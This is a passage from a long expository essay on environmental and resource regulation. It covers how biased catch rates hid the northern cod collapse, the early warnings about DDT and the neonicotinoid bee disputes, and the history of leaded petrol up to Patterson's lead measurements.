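| True stock (tonnes) | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 200,000 |
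| Squares with cod | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Cod in each of those squares (tonnes) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Trawlers' catch per hour (tonnes) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Research ship's catch per hour (tonnes) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Estimated stock (tonnes) | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 600,000 |
| Quota (tonnes) | 200,000 | 160,000 | 120,000 |
| Quota as a share of the true stock | 20% | 27% | 60% |

The trawlers' catch rate stayed the same while four-fifths of the cod disappeared. The government cut the quota twice and believed it was being careful, but the stock shrank faster than the quota, so the share of the stock that boats were allowed to take tripled.

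The research ship's results are accurate in this example because they contain no chance variation. Real survey results vary much more by chance. When fish are crowded together, most hauls come up nearly empty and a few are enormous, so the average depends on luck. Canada's surveys of the whole northern cod area went back only to 1983, and the 1986 survey gave an unusually high figure. The catch rates came from thousands of hours of fishing, which made them tempting to trust.

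Scientists could also check their estimates against later catches, but this took years. A ten-year-old cod caught in 1988 must have been alive in 1983, aged five. By adding up later catches from each year's brood and allowing for natural deaths, scientists can work out how many fish were alive in earlier years. This is fairly reliable once most of the brood has died. For fish still in the sea, they have to rely on surveys and catch rates, so the estimate used to set the next quota is the least certain. By 1989, enough of the fish from the early 1980s had died for the scientists to see how badly they had misjudged the stock in those years.

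George Rose and David Kulka examined the trawlers' records in *Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries* (1999) and found that catch rates had risen as the cod declined, because fish and boats were concentrating in the same places. Other fisheries have a similar problem. In 2001 Shelton Harley and colleagues compared commercial catch rates with research surveys in almost 300 data series and found that catch rates usually fell more slowly than the number of fish.

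The inshore fishers were less exposed to this bias because their traps stayed in one place and caught fewer cod when the fish withdrew from the coast. But a smaller catch could mean either that the stock had shrunk or that the fish had stayed in deeper water that summer, so the Alverson review could attribute the fishers' complaints to temperature. The Harris panel thought the scientists should have responded to the fishers' scepticism by looking harder at the weak points in their own methods.

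### Overfishing, cold water and scarce prey

The sea off Newfoundland was exceptionally cold around 1990. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada, capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat there, collapsed in 1991. The department's model shows the cod's spawning stock recovering through the 1980s, then plunging in the early 1990s. It also shows a large rise in deaths not caused by fishing. Natural causes alone would kill at most a third of the adult fish in a year at the earlier mortality rate of less than 0.4, and 92% at the peak rate of 2.5, around 1992 to 1994.

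The spawning stock kept falling until 1995, three years after the closure. Fishing alone does not easily explain this, although some continued.

Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers, two Canadian fisheries scientists, argued in 1994 that overfishing caused the collapse. The cod had survived similar cold spells before, when fleets were catching far fewer of them. Hutchings and Myers also doubted that so many fish had died naturally. A model based only on reported catches counts fish that crews threw overboard dead or landed illegally as natural deaths. The department's current model allows for some unreported catches, but nobody can now measure how many fish went unreported.

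The evidence about capelin is disputed too. In 2016 Kenneth Frank and colleagues argued that the capelin had moved beyond the reach of the surveys rather than collapsed. Alejandro Buren and colleagues replied in 2019 that the capelin had collapsed, citing several independent sources of data.

Overfishing was probably the main cause of the collapse, and cold and hunger probably made it faster and deeper. In the department's reconstruction, fishing killed more adult cod than natural causes did for most of the period from the 1950s to the 1980s, the opposite of what Huxley assumed. That left a smaller stock with fewer old fish to carry it through bad years. A government cannot control the temperature of the sea, so the possibility of a cold spell was a reason to set a lower quota.

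Scarce prey is a better explanation for the cod's slow recovery than for their collapse. Since 2004 fishing has killed less than 5% of the adult cod each year, yet the spawning stock barely grew between 2016 and 2024.

### The reopened fishery

Canada lifted the moratorium in 2024, 32 years after imposing it. It allowed total removals of 21,317 tonnes in the first season and 42,867 in the second. In June 2026 it set the commercial quota for the third at 59,000 tonnes, about 7% of the 1968 catch. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, reported the quota with concern.

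Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that the spawning stock was 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026, with a 95% range of 423,000 to 696,000. It gives a 70% probability that the cod are in the "Healthy Zone", the best of its three categories. The fishers' union, FFAW-Unifor, welcomed the result in *Northern Cod Assessment Shows Stock in Healthy Zone* (2026).

The label is due in large part to a change in the standard. Until 2023 the department placed the cod in the worst category, the "Critical Zone", if the spawning stock was below its 1980s average, which the department then estimated at roughly 800,000 tonnes. In October 2023 it adopted a new model and a new limit, which it first used in *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024*. The limit is now 40% of the spawning stock that would support the largest sustainable catch, or about 240,000 tonnes by the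 latest figures. The two models are not strictly comparable, but today's stock would probably still be critical by the old standard.

A lower limit may be justified if the sea can no longer feed as many cod. Capelin, which cod eat, have increased to 766,000 tonnes, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Stock Assessment of Divisions 2J+3KL Capelin to 2025* (2026), but remain below their level before the collapse. The danger is that whenever cod grow or survive less well, the standard for calling them healthy also falls, which is an official form of the shifting baseline. The department acknowledges that its view of the stock has tended to improve more than the amount of cod justifies.

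Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* denies that the new status reflects a meaningful increase in cod. That is too strong, since the department's current model shows the spawning stock growing by 60% between 2024 and 2026.

The department also estimated how different catches would affect the spawning stock. With no fishing, it found a 21% chance that the stock would be smaller in 2029 than in 2026. With a catch of 64,301 tonnes a year, the scenario closest to the new quota, the chance was 44%, though the risk of returning to the Critical Zone was only 5%.

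These probabilities depend on conflicting data. The 2025 research survey was incomplete, and fishers have returned fewer tags from marked cod than the larger catches should have produced. The department is leaving tagging data from 2020 onwards out of its model until it finds out why.

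## DDT and neonicotinoids: two generations of insecticide

The first warnings about DDT had better evidence behind them than fishermen's warnings about trawling, which officials could set aside because nobody had data on the fish. American government biologists tested DDT on birds, frogs and fish in the spring of 1945, a few months before the public could buy it, and published the results.

Chemists first made DDT in the 1870s, but nobody knew it killed insects until Paul Müller of the Swiss firm Geigy discovered this in 1939. It was cheap, and a sprayed wall kept killing insects for months. Invention & Technology's *The Short-lived Miracle Of DDT* describes its most famous wartime use, in Naples, where lice were spreading typhus in the winter of 1943–44. Health teams dusted 1.3 million people in and around the city with DDT and another insecticide, and by March there were only a few new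 cases a day.

### What biologists and entomologists said in 1944–46

Some of the warnings were prominent. In August 1944 *Time* magazine reported that small doses of DDT gave laboratory animals shivers and paralysis, and that the poison was cumulative. A year later the War Production Board released surplus DDT to civilians. According to *DDT Disbelievers* (Conis, 2016), the *Washington Post*'s front-page story on the release opened with the board's warning not to use DDT "to upset the balance of nature".

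On 22 August 1945 the Fish and Wildlife Service (1945) called DDT valuable but capable of considerable damage. Its research director, Clarence Cottam, said that the armed forces had needed it so urgently that its effects on other organisms "had to be overlooked". Hardly anyone had studied repeated spraying. At a New Jersey beach, wind had carried a dose of half a pound per acre over the neighbouring bay, and more than 75,000 young fish washed up dead.

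Entomologists were also concerned about wildlife, but less so. They considered DDT safe at low concentrations in restricted areas and wanted more research. Georgia's state entomologist warned that it might kill bees. The Agriculture Department's entomologists had asked for the wildlife tests and helped pay for them.

Cottam and Higgins (1946), in *DDT*, summarised those tests. In a Pennsylvania forest sprayed with five pounds per acre, the bird population fell from 1.6 pairs per acre to 0.5 birds per acre within three weeks. At two pounds per acre in Maryland, bird numbers fell by 12% in the first week, but also by 5% in an unsprayed area and 10% in a neighbouring one, so the spray had no clear effect. Fish were far more sensitive. A tenth of a pound per acre killed 43% of the fish in one pond.

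The two biologists also predicted that the worst damage would occur on farmland, because about 80% of American game birds depended on it and farmers would probably spray heavily and often.

In one experiment, researchers sprayed DDT on 17 nests containing eggs and 20 containing young birds, compared them with 36 unsprayed nests, and found no harm. The experiment could not have detected the damage that later caused nests to fail, because DDT in the mother's food thinned the eggshells before she laid, and the sprayed eggs already had their shells.

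The Fish and Wildlife Service (1946) advised using less than two pounds of DDT per acre in forests to protect birds, and no more than a fifth of a pound per acre where there were fish. These limits were based mostly on deaths within days or weeks of a single spraying. They did not account for what would happen if small doses accumulated.

Historians disagree about how many people heard the warnings. Edmund Russell argues that experts' debates about DDT's risks stayed largely out of public view. Conis disagrees, citing newspapers and the letters of two sisters in Claxton, Georgia, Dottie Colson and Mamie Plyler, who blamed crop-dusting planes for their families' illnesses and their dead bees and chickens. A state health official privately called the illnesses "all in their own minds". Neither he nor the sisters had good evidence about whether DDT was harmful at such doses, and the planes were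 also spraying more poisonous chemicals. The warnings about wildlife were clearly public, even if most buyers ignored them.

### A law without the power to refuse

Nobody had to settle these questions before selling DDT. The American law in force in 1945 dated from 1910 and did little more than forbid fraudulent labels, as Fisher, Winik and colleagues (1994) explain in *A Practitioner's Guide to the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act*. From 1947 manufacturers had to register pesticides with the Agriculture Department, but the department had no mandate to assess their environmental effects and could not refuse an application. Even if it told a company that a product broke the law, the company could obtain a "registration under protest".

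In 1964, Congress let the Department of Agriculture refuse or cancel pesticide registrations, but it did not direct regulators to reject pesticides that did unreasonable harm to the environment until 1972. Before then, the burden of proof lay with whoever objected to a pesticide. The department also sprayed DDT itself, on 4.9 million acres in 1957 alone.

American use of DDT peaked at about 80 million pounds in 1959. By then many insects had become resistant, because the few that survived each spraying passed on the traits that protected them. Sports Illustrated's *The Deadly Spray* (1960) reports that this led to demand for stronger compounds that killed a wider range of insects. Farmers who had come to rely on spraying looked for other insecticides instead of using less.

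### From plankton to eggshells

DDT barely dissolves in water but dissolves readily in fat. Animals break it down slowly, largely into a related compound called DDE, which lasts even longer. An animal that eats contaminated food every day therefore accumulates DDE until it loses as much each day as it takes in. If it absorbs all the DDE it eats, the balance is:

concentration in the animal = concentration in its food × (share of its body weight eaten per day ÷ share of its DDE lost per day)

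An animal that each day eats 10% of its weight and loses 1% of its DDE will end up with ten times the concentration in its food. If a second animal lives on the first, and a third on the second, at the same rates, the third will end up with 1,000 times the concentration in the first animal's food.

In 1967 George Woodwell and colleagues measured DDT and its breakdown products in a salt marsh on Long Island. They found 0.04 parts per million in plankton and 75 in a ring-billed gull, nearly 1,900 times as much. DDT also moved up the food chain on land. In 1958 Roy Barker of the Illinois Natural History Survey described how robins died from eating contaminated earthworms, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Uses of DDT*.

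Many birds of prey carried too little DDE to kill them but enough to thin their eggshells. A gland that draws calcium from the bird's blood forms the shell from calcium carbonate in about a day. DDE reduces the amount of calcium that reaches the shell, so a parent sitting on the egg may crush it.

The British biologist Derek Ratcliffe found the first good evidence of this. He had noticed broken eggs in peregrine falcons' nests, as Patuxent Research Notes' *DDE and birds of prey* recounts, and wondered whether shells had become thinner since the war. Museums and private collectors had thousands of old eggs, but he could not measure their thickness without breaking them. The blog Birds Outside My Window gives the index he used instead:

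shell index = weight of shell in milligrams ÷ (length × breadth in millimetres)

A shell's area is roughly proportional to its length times its breadth, so the index rises and falls with thickness. A peregrine egg measuring 51 by 41 millimetres with a shell of 3.8 grams has an index of 1.82. An egg of the same size with a shell 19% lighter has an index of 1.47.

In *Decrease in Eggshell Weight in Certain Birds of Prey* (1967), Ratcliffe reported that the shells of British peregrines had kept about the same weight for decades and then become about 19% lighter, beginning in 1947, soon after DDT came into general use. In *Chlorinated hydrocarbons and eggshell changes in raptorial and fish-eating birds* (1968), Hickey and Anderson found that the eggshells of three declining species of American birds of prey had thinned by 19% or more, also starting in 1947. In herring gull eggs from five states,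 they found thinner shells where there were more residues of DDT-like chemicals.

Many other things changed after the war, so the date alone was weak evidence of the cause. Stanley Wiemeyer and Richard Porter established the cause in 1970 by feeding DDE to captive American kestrels, whose eggshells became about 10% thinner. Chickens and quail hardly react to DDE, so a manufacturer who had tested DDT on the usual laboratory birds could have missed the effect, much as a test of diclofenac on a vulture species that tolerates it would have missed the drug's danger to other vultures.

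Insecticides also reduced bird numbers by killing adults. The British peregrine population crashed only after 1955, when farmers began to coat seed with aldrin and dieldrin, relatives of DDT that are much more poisonous to birds. Peregrines took in the poison by eating pigeons that had fed on the seed. Most ornithologists think that adult deaths from these chemicals contributed more to the British crash than thin shells did, whereas in North America DDE was probably the main cause.

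### *Silent Spring* and the 1972 ban

In 1945 Rachel Carson, who had worked for the Fish and Wildlife Service, offered *Reader's Digest* an article on the agency's DDT tests, but the magazine turned it down. Seventeen years later the *New Yorker* serialised *Silent Spring* (Carson, 1962) before the book appeared in September. In July a *New York Times* headline read "Silent Spring is now noisy summer".

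Carson brought together studies of poisoned birds, fish and people that specialists had published separately, and explained how persistent chemicals move through food chains. She did no new experiments. Her argument about the decline of birds of prey rested on the absence of young birds and on chemical residues. The eggshell evidence that later made it convincing came five years afterwards, when Ratcliffe published his results. She had less evidence for her warnings about cancer. She wanted far less indiscriminate spraying and more use of insects' natural enemies, but not an end to all insecticides.

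Four government committees recommended phasing out DDT between 1963 and 1969. One of their reports was the 1965 survey of pollution that contained the appendix on carbon dioxide. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *DDT Regulatory History* (1975) describes how campaigners sued to force the government to act, which led to a seven-month hearing with 125 expert witnesses. The hearing examiner recommended keeping the remaining uses. William Ruckelshaus, who headed the new agency, overruled him and on 14 June 1972 banned DDT on crops from the end of that year. He cited its persistence, its build-up in food chains and the availability of less harmful substitutes.

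By the time of the ban, Americans were using less than 12 million pounds of DDT a year, mostly on cotton. Insect resistance, better insecticides, public concern and earlier restrictions had already cut use by about 85%. The ban came 27 years after Cottam's first warning and five years after Ratcliffe's paper.

The birds recovered. In 1963 observers counted 417 nesting pairs of bald eagles in the United States outside Alaska, and by 2006 there were nearly 10,000. The ban on DDT was not the only cause, because biologists also bred peregrines in captivity and released thousands of them, and the law protected both species from shooting. But the released birds would have raised few young if their eggs had kept breaking.

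### Did the restrictions cost lives to malaria?

DDT's defenders, among them Richard Tren and Donald Roberts, argue that environmentalists turned governments and aid agencies against a chemical that could have saved people from malaria. DDT certainly saved lives, and Invention & Technology cites an estimate that it had prevented five million malaria deaths by 1950. DDT sprayed on the inside walls of houses kills mosquitoes that rest there after feeding. The parasite needs about 12 days inside a mosquito before it can infect anyone else, so killing mosquitoes within that time interrupts transmission even if many survive for a few days.

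The American ban on DDT did not apply to public health or exports. The global campaign to eradicate malaria had ended in 1969, three years before the ban, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant, as Bouwman, Bornman and colleagues explain in *DDT*. Sri Lanka, which DDT's defenders often cite, recorded only 17 malaria cases in 1963. It stopped spraying because the disease seemed beaten, and had about half a million cases in 1969. This resurgence is good evidence against stopping too early, but no environmental ban caused it.

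The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent pollutants that came into force in 2004, also lets countries use DDT against disease until they have affordable local alternatives. Around 2010, the world still used more than 5,000 tonnes a year for this purpose, mostly in India. Restrictions on farm use probably helped to keep DDT effective, because spraying fields exposes far more mosquitoes to it, including larvae in ditches, so resistance evolves faster.

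The critics' best evidence comes from South Africa, which stopped using DDT against malaria in 1996 and switched to pyrethroids, another family of insecticides. A mosquito species that resisted pyrethroids but not DDT then returned and caused serious outbreaks. The government went back to DDT and cases fell, although the worst-hit province introduced a better drug at about the same time. Some aid agencies were also reluctant to pay for indoor spraying in the 1980s and 1990s. This may have led to deaths elsewhere, but nobody has shown that it caused the tens of millions of deaths sometimes attributed to Carson.

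People in sprayed houses also face a risk. Bouwman and colleagues describe a study of Californian women who were 14 or younger when DDT came into use. Those with the most DDT in their blood later had about five times the breast cancer risk of those with the least. The case for spraying houses is still much stronger than the case for spraying cotton, because a family exposed to malaria may be better off with DDT on its walls.

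### Gaucho and the French beekeepers

European governments had much stricter rules by the 1990s, when neonicotinoids, a new group of insecticides, came into use. These chemicals resemble nicotine and attack insects' nerves. They are less poisonous to mammals and birds than many older insecticides, and they do not build up in fat as DDT does. They are also systemic, meaning the plant takes them up into its sap, so a farmer can protect the growing crop by sowing coated seed instead of spraying.

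In 1993, France authorised Gaucho, Bayer's seed coating containing the neonicotinoid imidacloprid, for sunflowers. After farmers first sowed the coated seed in 1994, beekeepers reported that many foraging bees did not return and that others hovered in front of the hive, apparently disoriented. Maxim and van der Sluijs report in *Seed-dressing systemic insecticides and honeybees* that affected apiaries lost 40–70% of their sunflower honey and, in winter, up to 30–50% of their hives, compared with a usual 5–10%. These figures come largely from beekeepers and do not establish what caused the losses.

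Bayer maintained that bees would not encounter imidacloprid in harmful amounts, but its method could detect the chemical in plants only above 10 parts per billion. When the agriculture ministry commissioned public research in 1997–98, it told scientists to use the lowest detection limit possible, but no lower than 10 parts per billion, although a technical institute had estimated that they would need a limit of about 1.4 for nectar. Later measurements, including Bayer's own, found about 3.3 parts per billion in sunflower pollen and 1.9 in nectar, both too low to detect under the ministry's original limit.

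Researchers then tested whether such small amounts harmed bees. In January 1997 three Bayer scientists gave 5,000 parts per billion as the lowest concentration with an observed effect on bees. From 1998 other scientists funded by Bayer reported effects at 20 parts per billion, and public researchers reported them at as little as 3. Bees had a safety margin of six to ten times on Bayer's later figure and practically none on the public researchers' figure. The teams had used different methods and measured different effects, because no standard test existed.

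France's official commission on toxic products was asked whether the seed coating Gaucho harmed bees near treated sunflowers and maize. As Maxim and van der Sluijs point out, it repeatedly answered a different question, saying that it could not show Gaucho to be the only cause of the country's bee losses. The commission had one bee specialist, and the ministry's pesticide office had three officials to handle 20,000 applications a year.

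The minister suspended the use of Gaucho on sunflowers in January 1999, citing the precautionary principle. Its use on maize was suspended in July 2004, after the country's highest administrative court had twice told the ministry to reconsider. Bayer rejected much of Maxim and van der Sluijs's account, and the European Environment Agency published the company's objections with the two researchers' reply.

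French beekeepers kept reporting losses after 1999. Contaminated maize pollen, residues in the soil or another seed insecticide, fipronil, could explain this, but so could parasitic mites and disease. Removing Gaucho from one crop was therefore a poor test of how much it had contributed to the losses.

### What the approval tests missed

Regulators had designed their bee tests for sprays, which leave piles of dead bees outside the hive. The first step was to find the LD50, the dose that kills half the bees within 48 hours, and calculate:

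hazard quotient = amount applied per hectare ÷ LD50

A high quotient led to further tests in tents and fields. For coated seed, the amount per hectare is a poor guide to what a bee swallows, which depends on how much reaches the pollen and nectar. A 48-hour test also cannot show what happens to a colony that eats stored pollen for weeks, or to a forager that survives but cannot find its way home.

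In 2012 Mickaël Henry and colleagues tested whether a non-lethal dose of the neonicotinoid thiamethoxam stops honeybees from returning to their hive. They glued tiny radio tags to bees, dosed some of them, released them all away from the hive and recorded which returned. They estimated that between 10% and 32% of the dosed bees failed to return because of the insecticide. Critics replied that bees in the field would rarely take such a dose in one meal.

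Manufacturers relied more on field trials, which are more realistic than laboratory tests but less able to detect harm. Lagarde (2017) notes in *The measures implemented to reduce the impact of plant protection products* that researchers could not reproduce under natural conditions the behavioural effects they had seen in the laboratory. But bees may fly 12 kilometres for food, so those from supposedly unexposed colonies can visit treated fields, and colonies also vary. James Cresswell calculated in 2011 that realistic doses of imidacloprid would reduce honeybees' performance by 6–20%, and that the published field trials were too small to detect a change of that size. The trials' findings of no harm were therefore weak evidence of safety.

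European law also required extra evidence for chemicals with a half-life in soil of more than three months. Bayer's own figures for Gaucho were 188 and 249 days in two soils, which would leave roughly a quarter to a third of each year's dose when the farmer sowed again.

Regulators tested neonicotinoids far more thoroughly than anyone had tested DDT before 1945, but they relied on methods that suited the previous generation of products. They also tested mainly honeybees. A honeybee colony has tens of thousands of workers and can replace many lost foragers, but when a solitary bee fails to return, no other bee tends her nest.

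### The field trials and the European ban

In January 2013 the European Food Safety Authority found that some uses of three neonicotinoids (imidacloprid, clothianidin and thiamethoxam) posed high risks to bees, and that there were large gaps in the data on other uses. That December the European Union banned the three insecticides on crops that attract bees, such as oilseed rape, with some exceptions.

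Better field trials followed. In Sweden, Maj Rundlöf and colleagues compared eight fields of oilseed rape grown from clothianidin-coated seed with eight untreated fields. They reported in 2015 that bumblebee colonies grew less near the treated fields, and solitary bees nested at six of the untreated fields but none of the treated ones. They found no clear effect on honeybee colonies.

The largest trial, which Ben Woodcock and colleagues published in *Science* in 2017, covered 33 sites in Germany, Hungary and the United Kingdom. Bayer and the Swiss company Syngenta paid for most of it. The researchers placed honeybees, bumblebees and solitary mason bees beside oilseed rape grown with clothianidin, thiamethoxam or neither. In Hungary, honeybee colonies near clothianidin-treated rape had 24% fewer workers the following spring. In Germany, the researchers found no lasting harm and some benefits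 while the crop was in flower. Comparisons in the United Kingdom were difficult because so many colonies died over the winter, including at untreated sites.

The German colonies were healthier and collected much less of their food from oilseed rape, which may explain the difference. If so, how much a seed coating harms bees can depend on whether wild flowers grow nearby, and a trial in one country may mislead regulators in another.

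Syngenta objected that of 258 comparisons in the study, 238 showed no significant effect, nine showed harm and seven showed a benefit. This is a reasonable objection to the honeybee results, because at the usual one-in-20 threshold about 13 of the 254 usable comparisons would look significant by chance, and the trial produced 16. The results for wild bees are harder to dismiss. Across all three countries, bumblebees produced fewer queens and mason bees fewer eggs where their nests contained more neonicotinoid residue. Some of that residue was imidacloprid, which the team had not used, so it must have remained from earlier crops or come from elsewhere. The link between residue and reproduction is only a correlation, but it agrees with the Swedish experiment.

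In April 2018, 24 years after the first French reports, EU governments voted to ban all use of the three chemicals outside permanent greenhouses. By then the evidence of harm was strong for wild bees but mixed for honeybees, which the dispute had originally been about.

### Yields, substitutes and the rules in 2026

The manufacturer Bayer (2026) argues that neonicotinoids replaced insecticides that often met less strict safety standards, and that coating seed reduces the amount released into the environment. The quantities are small. Gaucho applied 56–70 grams of imidacloprid per hectare of sunflowers, while the experimental forest sprayings of 1945 applied roughly one to six kilograms of DDT per hectare. But imidacloprid kills a honeybee at a dose several thousand times smaller than DDT does, so comparing weights is a poor way to compare harm. Bayer's *Bee Myths* (2019) also says that honeybees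 are in no danger of extinction. This is true because beekeepers breed new colonies, but breeding honeybees does not help wild bees.

Farmers' case for neonicotinoids is strongest where a pest has no other good remedy. British growers of oilseed rape lost neonicotinoid seed coatings in 2013 and turned to pyrethroid sprays, which the cabbage stem flea beetle increasingly resists. By 2025 the country's oilseed rape area was well under half its 2012 peak, though dry autumns and prices also contributed to the decline. In 2020, two years after France banned neonicotinoids, aphids spread a virus through its sugar beet and the national yield fell by about 30%. France then allowed coated beet seed again for two seasons.

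On other crops, the coating is often used where the pest it targets is absent. French sunflowers rarely needed it, according to Maxim and van der Sluijs. In 2019, Spyridon Mourtzinis and colleagues combined 194 soybean trials from 14 US states and found negligible benefits for most farmers. Seed companies often sell seed already coated, so farmers may use an insecticide without deciding to. Allowing coatings only where monitoring found a serious pest would keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the exposure.

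The EU's outdoor ban remains in force, and in 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that governments may not issue emergency permits for seed coated with the banned insecticides. Acetamiprid, a neonicotinoid that is much less toxic to bees, has EU approval until 2033. France bans it as well, and in August 2025 the French Constitutional Council struck down an attempt to bring it back. Britain kept the outdoor ban after leaving the EU but allowed emergency use of thiamethoxam on sugar beet, approving applications in four successive years before refusing one in January 2025.

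American farmers still use neonicotinoids widely. The EPA exempts articles that contain a registered pesticide from separate registration if the pesticide protects only the article itself. Fisher and colleagues give the example of paint with a preservative. The agency applies the same exemption to coated seed, although the insecticide spreads through the whole plant. New York and Vermont laws against neonicotinoid coatings on maize, soybean and wheat seed are due to take effect in 2029.

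## Leaded petrol and CFCs: one danger known in advance, one not

Bayer had to submit safety tests before it could sell Gaucho in France, but General Motors needed no permission to begin selling leaded petrol in February 1923. Its chemist Thomas Midgley had just admitted that the company had no experimental data on the danger. Five years later, Midgley and two colleagues developed the first widely used CFC, a refrigerant that seemed to harm nobody.

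Scientists criticized the lead additive before it went on sale, but the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. CFCs were sold for more than 40 years before anyone warned about them, yet nearly all production ended within 36 years of that warning. The two products had the same inventor and, at first, the same companies behind them, so these cannot explain why CFCs were phased out faster once the danger was raised.

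### Warnings before the first sale

A petrol engine gets more work out of its fuel if it compresses the mixture of fuel and air more tightly before the spark. But under high compression some of the mixture burns much too fast and the engine "knocks", which can damage it. Charles Kettering, Midgley's superior, explained this to a government conference recorded in the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). In December 1921 Midgley's team found that about one part of tetraethyl lead in 1,300 parts of petrol would stop the knocking.

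Tetraethyl lead, the compound added to petrol, was so poisonous that the US government had evaluated it as a weapon during the First World War. William Mansfield Clark, a chemist who knew of that work, told the Public Health Service in October 1922 that lead dust would probably hang low over busy roads. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, then wrote to General Motors' chairman, Pierre du Pont, that tiny daily amounts of lead could poison people because it accumulates in the body.

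In a reply quoted by the European Environment Agency, Midgley said the company had considered the matter seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

Alcohol could also prevent knock, and Kettering himself told the conference that alcohols allowed high compression. Kovarik (1994), in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, argues that the company chose lead over other viable additives. Profit was probably a large part of the reason, since General Motors could patent the use of tetraethyl lead but not of alcohol. Alcohol was also less practical, because it had to make up a tenth or more of the fuel and American distilleries produced far too little to supply every car.

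General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell the additive. They kept the word "lead" out of its name and its advertising.

### The refinery deaths and the 1925 conference

In late October 1924, workers making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Five died within days and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. At least six others had already died at a DuPont factory and a General Motors laboratory. Newspapers printed pictures of men in straitjackets, and several cities and states, including New York, banned leaded petrol.

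The companies answered that the workers had handled the concentrated additive, whereas drivers would use it heavily diluted. This distinction was fair, but it did not address Clark's concern about lead dust from exhausts. The deaths drew attention to the danger of handling the concentrate rather than to exhaust lead, which would eventually affect the public.

General Motors had paid the government's Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals, under an agreement that let the Ethyl Corporation comment on and approve the reports before publication. The bureau published its findings the day after the fifth Bayway death, and the *New York Times* reported that there was no danger to the public. Several medical scientists, including the dean of Harvard's medical school, objected that the bureau had used too few animals for too short a time. Hubert Work, the minister responsible for the bureau,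 later told the conference that people had taken the report as final when it was "really a progress report".

Yandell Henderson of Yale had refused to join the bureau's research because General Motors was paying for it. He would study the additive only on the assumption that nobody should sell it widely without "absolute proof" that it posed no danger to the public. No experiment can provide such proof, so his standard would have kept almost any new chemical off the market.

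Cumming opened the conference in Washington on 20 May 1925, after the Ethyl Corporation had suspended sales earlier that month. He told the delegates that no federal law let his service restrict the additive, even if they found it harmful. The service could only investigate and inform the public, though he said the industry had assured him that nobody would need to use force.

Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save oil, and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, replied that a company might control lead inside a factory, but asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?" Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before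 the public and the government noticed.

Work had expected the deliberations to last several days, but they ended in one. The delegates asked Cumming to appoint a committee, and the company agreed not to resume sales until the committee reported.

### What 252 men could and could not show

The committee's seven members had about seven months. Their investigators examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati, two Ohio cities where leaded petrol had been on sale longest:

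| Group | Number of men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary petrol | 36 |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 |
| Garage workers handling ordinary petrol | 21 |
| Garage workers handling leaded petrol | 57 |
| Workers in industries with a known lead hazard | 61 |

The doctors measured the lead in the men's faeces and looked for red blood cells stippled with tiny dots, an early sign of lead poisoning. The drivers who used leaded petrol showed no definite signs of absorbing lead. Garage workers who handled it had absorbed somewhat more than those who did not, but far less than the men in the lead industries. None of the drivers or garage workers had symptoms that the doctors could attribute to the petrol. In January 1926 the committee concluded that there were "no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded petrol if suitable regulations controlled its sale and use.

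The study could detect fairly rapid poisoning in healthy working men. But most of them had used leaded petrol for no more than two years, so a disease that takes 20 years to develop would not have appeared. The study also included no children, although doctors in the United States and Australia had already described children poisoned by lead paint. No one tested the men's memory or intelligence, so a small loss of either would have gone unnoticed.

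The groups were also small. If leaded petrol had made one driver in 100 ill within two years, there would still have been a 46% chance that none of the 77 drivers fell ill, yet the same rate across the country would have made more than a million Americans sick. And leaded petrol was still rare, so even the streets of Dayton contained much less lead than they would once most cars used it.

The committee warned that if leaded petrol became widespread, "conditions may arise very different from those studied by us", and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause chronic disease. In its report to the US Public Health Service, it asked for public money to continue the research. The service drew up model rules for the states, *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-ethyl Lead Investigation*, but the research did not continue. Sales resumed in 1926. According to *ETHYL*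 (Kovarik, 2005), about 90% of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976.

### Kehoe's rule

For the next four decades, companies that made or sold the additive paid for nearly all the research on it. Robert Kehoe, who was the Ethyl Corporation's medical adviser and ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, did much of the work. At the 1925 conference he had promised that the company would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone could show it was an actual danger to the public. He argued that until then, nobody should discard such a useful product "on the basis of opinions".

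Historians call this Kehoe's rule, or the Kehoe paradigm. It placed the burden of proof on critics, who lacked his laboratory's money and access to workers. The rule would have been more defensible if someone independent had been looking for the damage.

Kehoe also argued on scientific grounds that people naturally take in lead and excrete it, because he found lead in everyone he tested, including people who did not handle the additive. He believed lead did harm only above a threshold of about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. In the 1930s he looked for people untouched by industry and found lead in Mexican villagers too. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery, so their lead levels did not show what was natural either.

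### Patterson's seawater and ice

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came across the problem while using lead isotopes to measure the age of the Earth. Lead from the air and laboratory equipment kept contaminating his samples, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory. There he could measure concentrations that other scientists could not separate from contamination.

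In the early 1960s Patterson and Mitsunobu Tatsumoto found several times more lead in surface seawater than in deep water. Because these layers mix slowly, the excess near the surface suggested that the lead had arrived recently. Patterson compared the amounts with the known sources and concluded that leaded petrol could account for much of it.

In a 1965 paper, Patterson argued that Kehoe had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones. He calculated that the average American carried about 100 times as much lead as people had before lead mining and smelting began. The journal sent the paper to Kehoe for review. Kehoe thought Patterson ignorant of medicine but recommended publication so that others could see the paper's faults.

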